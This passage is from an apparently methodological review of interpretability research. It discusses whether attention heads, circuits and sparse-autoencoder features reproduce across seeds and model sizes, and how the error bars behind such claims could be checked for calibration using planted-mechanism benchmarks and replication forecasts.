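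Matching heads across models can create agreement by itself, because every model has some head that attends most to a given word, even if its heads differ only by noise. Researchers should therefore match heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another, with random heads from the same layer as controls. A model with no adequate match should count as a failure, because dropping it would inflate the share of models in which the claim holds.

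### Heads that arrive on time in different layers

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how a model uses context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott measured how far apart the model's internal vectors for "lamb" were in two such sentences, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

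In the main release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 stood out. One gave 76% of its attention to the clue word ("marinated"), 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. Disabling these heads reduced the model's performance much more than disabling two other heads in the same layer.

Rivière and Trott then examined nine more training runs of Pythia-14M with different seeds. Performance rose sharply at similar points in every run, and attention to the clue word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, although final performance varied. The head that attended most to the clue word was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. So the claim that layer 3 resolves ambiguous nouns in Pythia-14M would be true of the main release but misleading about the architecture.

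Nine runs are enough to show that the layer varies, but too few to estimate precisely how often. If the head was in layer 3 in four of the nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 14% to 79%. The replication also covered only performance and attention. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main release, so the evidence that the layer 4 heads do the same job is limited to their attention pattern and timing.

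Trott found a similar pattern for a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token. He compared nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every size, these heads usually emerged after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Growth curves from two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from different sizes had an average of 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated, so these figures mostly confirm the shared timing. The heads' position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they again tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4.

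In the larger Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott found heads that still attended to the clue word when extra words came before the noun ("friendly sort of lamb") or when the clue was a verb. No head in Pythia-14M did so in both cases. Yet disabling six such heads in the larger model had only about a thirtieth of the effect seen in the smaller one, and no effect in the layer that performed best. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has several heads with overlapping functions. An effect size measured in a small model may therefore poorly predict the effect in a larger one, even if both have heads of the same type.

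### Circuits across training and scale

The most extensive comparison of circuits across models is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks, including IOI and year completion, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they took the smallest circuit they found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

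In Pythia-160M, the heads in a circuit changed during training while the model's performance stayed fairly steady. One head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that function near the end of training, just as another head gained it.

To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M and split it into three steps. They scored each step by dividing the effect of removing the relevant heads by the effect of removing everything that could feed the same destination. They identified the heads by their behaviour at each checkpoint, so a new head could replace an old one without lowering the score. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were stable and generally above 50%. They were above 70% for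 the last step, in which heads raise the right name or suppress the wrong one. The scores were also high in the larger models.

This is good evidence that the same steps matter across sizes, but a score of 50% leaves room for other routes. Pythia-160M's circuit had no heads for detecting duplicate tokens, while other sizes did. Heads that suppress repeated names help on IOI in Pythia but lower the score of the right answer in GPT-2 small. The finding that language models solve IOI in three steps may therefore hold in Pythia as well as GPT-2, even though the finding about suppression heads does not.

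The main comparisons are across checkpoints and model sizes, not seeds. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, but those from one run share the same initial weights, so they can't show how much a second run would differ. The IOI results also come from only 70 prompts. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that other model families may behave differently.

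*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* later extended the range of model families, studying five models from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example of a task to the next, but not specific to the task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to the task, but not consistent between examples. Two models' IOI circuits could therefore look alike simply because both include components that serve almost every task. A useful control would be to compare one model's IOI circuit with the other's circuit for an unrelated task.

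### Small networks with more than one solution

Most circuit studies examine a single model, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They also describe evidence that an average over seeds can be the wrong summary. When a model is close to the point where an ability emerges, runs that differ only by chance can fall into separate clusters that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms.

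The training data can also determine which solution a model learns. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned either a grammatical rule or a shortcut, depending on the mix of simple and complex sentences. For example, "the verb agrees with the subject" and "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" give the same answer on most short sentences. If half the seeds learned each rule, a measure that is 1 for the first rule and 0 for the second would average 0.5, which describes none of the models. The right result to report is the share of seeds that learned each rule.

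Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can estimate these shares well. If 10% of seeds learn a solution, training 29 seeds gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the six small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues used as a positive control, copying and table lookup always relied on the same two types of component. If the six are independent training runs, the 95% interval for the share of such networks with this division is 54% to 100%.

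Finding algorithm X in every seed is weak evidence that the networks use it if other algorithms would fit equally well, as in Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR networks. To compare seeds, researchers need to run the same tests for every candidate algorithm on every seed. For the conflicting accounts of networks that learn group operations, this would have shown how much of the disagreement came from differences in method and how much from differences between the networks.

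### Do the same SAE features come back?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has its own random seed, separate from the seed of the language model it is trained on. Researchers can therefore train many SAEs with different seeds on the same language model's activations, which takes much less compute than retraining the language model.

Each feature in an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Studies usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.7, where 1 means an identical direction, but their other matching criteria vary.

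Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They called a feature shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a best match. They trained 96 SAEs and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same decoder rule with three SAEs and required a match in both of the others.

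All the SAEs in the table are of the TopK type, which keeps only the k most active features for each token.

| Study | Language model | Features per SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two SAEs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% shared by two SAEs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other SAEs; 10% in at most 5% |
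| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% in both other SAEs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 128 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 56% in both other SAEs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3% in both other SAEs |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The average reappearance rate in GPT-2 was about 75%, which is a fairer comparison with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than the 52% in the table. Using one-to-one or best-match pairing made little difference in either study, so the gap probably comes from the models, the layers, the size of the SAEs and the stricter requirement on encoders. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs get larger or use more features at once, and rises with longer training. At k = 256, Lim and colleagues' SAEs used 256 features to describe a vector of only 512 numbers, and almost four-fifths of their features were rarely or never active.

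The matches are not due to chance, since no feature had a match at 0.7 when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one SAE's decoder vectors. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

An average rate doesn't show how sharply features divide into those that reappear often and those that rarely do. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one were missing from all eight others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split, with many features in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

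For a claim about one feature, that feature's own reappearance rate is therefore a better error bar than the average, but estimating it takes many SAEs. The 95% interval for the rate is 16% to 100% if the feature is found in both of two other SAEs, and 96% to 100% if it is found in all of 95.

### Missing features and shared subspaces

A feature that doesn't reappear can still be easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE evidently misses some interpretable features, so a feature's absence from one SAE is poor evidence that the language model lacks the concept.

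Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in GPT-2 mattered less on average. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often.

Many of these features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model stores some information in a three-dimensional region of its activations. One SAE might use three perpendicular directions there, while another uses a direction halfway between all three. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of the first SAE's directions, so it counts as missing, even though both SAEs captured the region. In GPT-2, one SAE's unstable features spanned approximately the same space as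 another's. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Training more SAEs would give a more precise estimate of how often such a feature reappears, but it wouldn't make the feature better defined. A claim about the region could be reproducible even if a claim about a single direction in it is not. Gerasimov and colleagues don't say that this explains every unstable feature.

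Heap and colleagues showed that SAE features from random networks get good interpretability scores. Checking whether features are stable helps with this problem. Most features in a GPT-2 with random weights failed to reappear, while a large group of features in the trained GPT-2 was stable.

### Proposed remedies

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE has a larger effect but may reduce accuracy. An older design that penalises total activation had under 1% unstable features and 81% stable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, had 3% unstable features and explained 88%.

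Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most frequently recurring ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the SAE's weights. Other groups have tied features to examples in the data, put them in a fixed order, or trained SAEs on text generated by the language model itself.

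Researchers who have only one SAE could try to predict which of its features are stable. Lim and colleagues built a classifier that uses six statistics from a single run, such as how often a feature is active and how close its decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. The 87% somewhat overstates the classifier's performance because they left out features that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

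The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small, it scored 77% when the statistics were rescaled for that model, but 41%, worse than guessing, when they weren't. Anyone who uses the classifier on a new model family should first check it against a few retrained SAEs.

None of these remedies guarantees that a stable feature is correct. A researcher could get perfect stability by using the same seed every time. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs started from one seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains some of the similarity another group found between features in neighbouring layers. Most studies of SAE seeds also train every SAE on the same data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

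### Too few models to compare

Retraining an SAE doesn't show whether a finding would survive retraining the language model. A feature that appears in all of 95 SAEs trained on one GPT-2 is a dependable finding about that model, but a GPT-2 trained from another seed might not have it. To account for variation in both the language model's training and the SAE's, a researcher would need several language models and several SAEs for each, and would then resample the language models first and the SAEs within each one second.

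Few sets of language models trained with different seeds are available. They include the 25 BERT models, the nine extra runs of each of the smaller Pythia models, and ten GPT-2 models from the Mistral project, which Sellam and colleagues mention. Each BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and current models take far more computation to train. For most current models, outsiders have only one set of final weights. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

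If a mechanism appears in three model families, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, a standard error over the three would have no clear meaning, because nobody drew them from a defined population. It is better to list the models in which the claim held and those in which it failed, with their sizes and training data. With nine seeds of one architecture, a researcher can report the share of seeds in which the claim held, with an interval. Nine successes out of nine would give an interval of 66% to 100%. With only one set of weights, the researcher should name the model when stating the claim.

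## How could one check that these error bars are calibrated?

To check whether a method's 95% intervals are calibrated, one can apply it to many cases with known answers and count how often the intervals contain them. A single interval isn't enough, because even a badly calibrated method produces many intervals that contain the true value. A very large sample can supply the known answer for a number such as an attention head's mean effect. More data may not reveal which circuit a network uses, so for claims about circuits, researchers build networks with a mechanism they chose in advance.

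### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a researcher has 50 intervals labelled 95%, each from an independent case with a known answer, and decides to reject the label if 44 or fewer of the intervals contain the known answer.

| True coverage of the method | Expected number covered, of 50 | Chance that the researcher rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 4% |
| 90% | 45 | 38% |
| 80% | 40 | 95% |

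Fifty cases are enough to tell 95% coverage from 80%, but not from 90%. It would take about 180 cases to detect 90% coverage four times out of five, with a similar risk of a false alarm.

The cases also have to be independent. Intervals for 50 heads computed from the same 100 prompts are not, since one unusual set of prompts could make many of them miss together. Average coverage can also hide poor coverage of the most important heads. If the intervals always cover the true effects of 40 heads with negligible effects, but cover those of the ten important heads only 75% of the time, the expected number covered is still 47.5 out of 50, or 95%.

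### A large sample as the truth

Asiaee ran this kind of check on the confidence sequences for faithfulness, using one simplified version of the network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee took the mean score over 100,000 random runs as the true value. For any score between 0 and 1, the standard error of that mean is at most 0.0016. Asiaee then repeated the evaluation 500 times under each setting, with up to 2,000 runs each time, and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

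In the repeated-checking setting, the interval was checked after every ten runs, and the evaluation stopped once the interval excluded a value chosen in advance. In the adaptive setting, runs were concentrated on certain interventions and the results were reweighted.

| Label | Betting, random sampling | Betting, adaptive sampling | Betting, repeated checking | Hoeffding, every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
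| 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.0% | 100% |

Every figure is at or above its label. The lowest, 93.0%, is for intervals labelled 90%. With 500 repetitions, the 95% interval for the 96.6% figure runs from about 94.6% to 98.0%, so the simulation agrees with the mathematical guarantee but couldn't have established it alone.

The Hoeffding intervals are conservative rather than calibrated. Asiaee didn't test the ordinary interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the results don't show how the error bars in a typical paper would perform.

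The same check would be feasible for patching effects in GPT-2 small, on which Wang and colleagues have already run 100,000 IOI prompts. But the large sample has to come from the population the claim is about. In the earlier example with ten templates, the interval for new prompts from those templates was 0.40 ± 0.033, while the standard error for new templates was 0.038. If the large sample came from the same ten templates, the check would show 95% coverage, even though the same intervals would cover the mean over all templates of that kind only about 60% of the time.

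### Planting a mechanism

One way to plant a mechanism is to compile a short program into a transformer's weights with Tracr. The resulting circuit is known, but the network differs greatly from a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it never stores features in overlapping directions, which trained networks are thought to do.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used compiled networks as templates for training new ones. They assigned each part of the compiled circuit to a component of the new network, then trained on three goals at once:

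1. The new network should give the right answers.
2. Swapping a circuit component's activation for its value on another input should change the output exactly as the same swap does in the compiled network.
3. Swapping the activation of any component outside the circuit should leave the output unchanged.

Without the third goal, other components can do part of the computation while the planted ones still pass their tests. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

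The planted answer is only as reliable as this training. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, which the training had never done, some components outside the circuit affected the output. The list of edges is also less reliable than the list of components, because the training swapped whole components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that keeping only the listed edges could lose part of the computation, so they kept every outgoing edge of each planted component.

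### What discovery methods recover

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, ran several discovery methods on 16 planted networks. One of their measures, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so guessing gives 0.5. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC, at least 0.95.

Despite the high AUROC, the recovered circuits contained many errors. When each method could keep no more edges than the planted circuit had, a median of 58% of the edges EAP-IG kept were correct, and it found 58% of the planted ones. For Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, the figures were 71% and 56%. The AUROC is much higher because circuits are small. In a network with 262 edges, a circuit with 5.7% of them has 15. Even if a planted edge outranks 95% of the 247 edges outside the circuit, about 12 wrong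 edges still rank above it.

Mueller and colleagues tested methods for finding circuits on a network with a planted IOI circuit. Their best method had an AUROC of 0.81 and random scores averaged 0.44, but exact patching of each edge scored 0.28, so it tended to rank planted edges below the rest. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, exact patching had produced the most faithful circuits of any method. They suggest its results were uneven because they gave it fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it measures each edge separately, which can mispredict the effect of removing several together. If the second reason is right, perfectly calibrated intervals for every edge's effect would still have led to the wrong circuit. This is one network, so the size of the failure may not be typical.

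A wrong circuit can also get a better faithfulness score than the right one. Geng and colleagues altered planted circuits without changing their size and compared them with the originals. On one task, with zeros as the replacement activations, the altered circuit scored better in 72% of comparisons. In a separate test of those cases, with activations from other prompts, the altered circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the original did. When the faithfulness score used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the altered circuit scored better in only 1% of comparisons. This contrast is partly expected, because the networks' training never included zeros.

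Planted networks can also test claims about what a component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled 163 components in 84 of the InterpBench networks with one of five roles, such as combining two inputs or moving information between positions. AI agents then experimented on each component and chose a role for it. They were right 67% to 79% of the time, depending on the language model behind them. Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The agent with the most accurate role choices described the overall task correctly in 75% of networks, while another agent did so in 83%.

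These percentages measure accuracy, not calibration. An agent that is right 79% of the time is well calibrated if it reports 79% confidence and overconfident if it reports 99%. The agents in this study only decided whether their evidence supported or refuted each hypothesis. Asking them for a probability as well would make it possible to test calibration with the same benchmark.

### Testing an uncertainty statement about a circuit

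Nobody appears to have used planted networks to measure the coverage of uncertainty statements about circuits. Méloux and colleagues made one such statement about GPT-2 small, reporting that seven edges appeared in more than 80% of their 330 year-completion circuits, but no one can check how many of the seven belong to the model's mechanism.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one graph of a model's internal features under several threshold settings and records the share of settings in which each edge survives. Parekh likens this share to the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit, but notes that it carries no formal guarantee. One check compares the share with the edge's survival under a setting left out of the calculation. Passing this check shows that the settings agree, but they could all keep the same wrong edge. The share had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of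 ablation.

In networks with planted circuits, a researcher could group edges by selection frequency and count how many in each group are real. If 200 edges had frequencies of about 95% and only 140 were in the planted circuits, an edge with that frequency would have about a 70% chance of being real. A claim about a whole circuit could specify two sets of edges, a core that is entirely in the circuit and a larger set that contains the whole circuit. Its coverage would be the share of planted networks in which both parts of the claim are true.

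That second test needs many different networks, because redrawing prompts on one network tests the same mechanism again. Tan and colleagues started with 84 InterpBench networks but dropped 48 because they had the same circuit as one of eight others. They also trained networks for 30 more programs, but 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. They sorted the remaining networks into 23 groups of related networks. If a method covered the planted circuit in all 23 groups, the 95% interval for its true coverage would be 85% to 100%.

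Making more networks is feasible, since Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card for each. At Tan and colleagues' success rate of 8 in 30, getting 50 more would take nearly 190 programs, some of which would probably be duplicates.

### Do planted circuits resemble learned ones?

A calibration test on planted networks is useful for language models only if the methods make similar errors on both. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that planted networks resemble ordinarily trained ones. In the example they show, the planted network's weight distribution was much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled network's was. They also removed the components that Conmy and colleagues' algorithm rejected at various thresholds. The resulting changes in accuracy correlated better between planted and ordinary networks than between compiled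 and ordinary ones.

But these networks are tiny, and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Training also pushes everything outside the planted circuit to have no effect, so the backup routes that make real circuits ambiguous should be rare. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. The small gradients could explain why plain EAP did badly, so an error bar tuned to EAP's mistakes on these networks might be wrong for GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer.

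Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less well in 8.7% of pairs from planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained models. The tasks and candidate circuits also differed between the two groups, so the gap can't be attributed to planting alone. Many of these reversals were small. In the pretrained models, the average loss in agreement was one or two percentage points for each discovery method, and with 100 test prompts, some of those reversals are probably noise.

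Calibration learned in one setting can fail in another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compared scores for links between genes with experiments that had disrupted those genes. Read as probabilities, the scores were off by 27 to 47 percentage points on average. Adjusting them to match the observed frequencies cut the error to 6 to 8 points. But an adjustment learned on one type of cell left errors of 32 to 42 points on another type, compared with at most 3 points for an adjustment learned on that second type itself. These links describe gene regulation, not circuits inside a network, but an adjustment learned on planted circuits could also fail on a language model.

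Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. This is reasonable unless the failure comes from a quirk such as tiny gradients. Passing is weaker evidence, because 95% coverage on planted circuits would show that a method can work when there is one clean mechanism to find, but its coverage on a language model could still be much lower.

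### Scoring forecasts of replications

Researchers can also test their judgment on ordinary language models, without knowing the true mechanism. They would state the probability that a specific result will hold, such as "removing this head will lower the logit difference by at least 0.2 on new templates", before another group repeats the experiment. The two groups would agree in advance what counts as success and publish every outcome.

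A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher gives 20 claims a 90% chance each, and 14 replicate. The score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/20 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. A forecast of 70% for each claim would have scored 0.21. If the claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of replicating, 14 or fewer would replicate only about 1% of the time, so even 20 claims can reveal overconfidence this large.

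AI agents that repeat published experiments could make such outcomes much easier to collect. Wang, Fang and colleagues retested 16 papers in a suitable format, but one couldn't score forecasts about the retest from the published results because they don't include how many claims held up.

A wrong explanation can replicate, so accurate forecasts of replications don't show that the explanation is right. In the network with two interchangeable routes, a researcher who gave a 99% chance that the same algorithm would return route B again could score very well and still wrongly believe that the network depends on B alone. It would be better to forecast an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results, such as removing B and leaving A in place.
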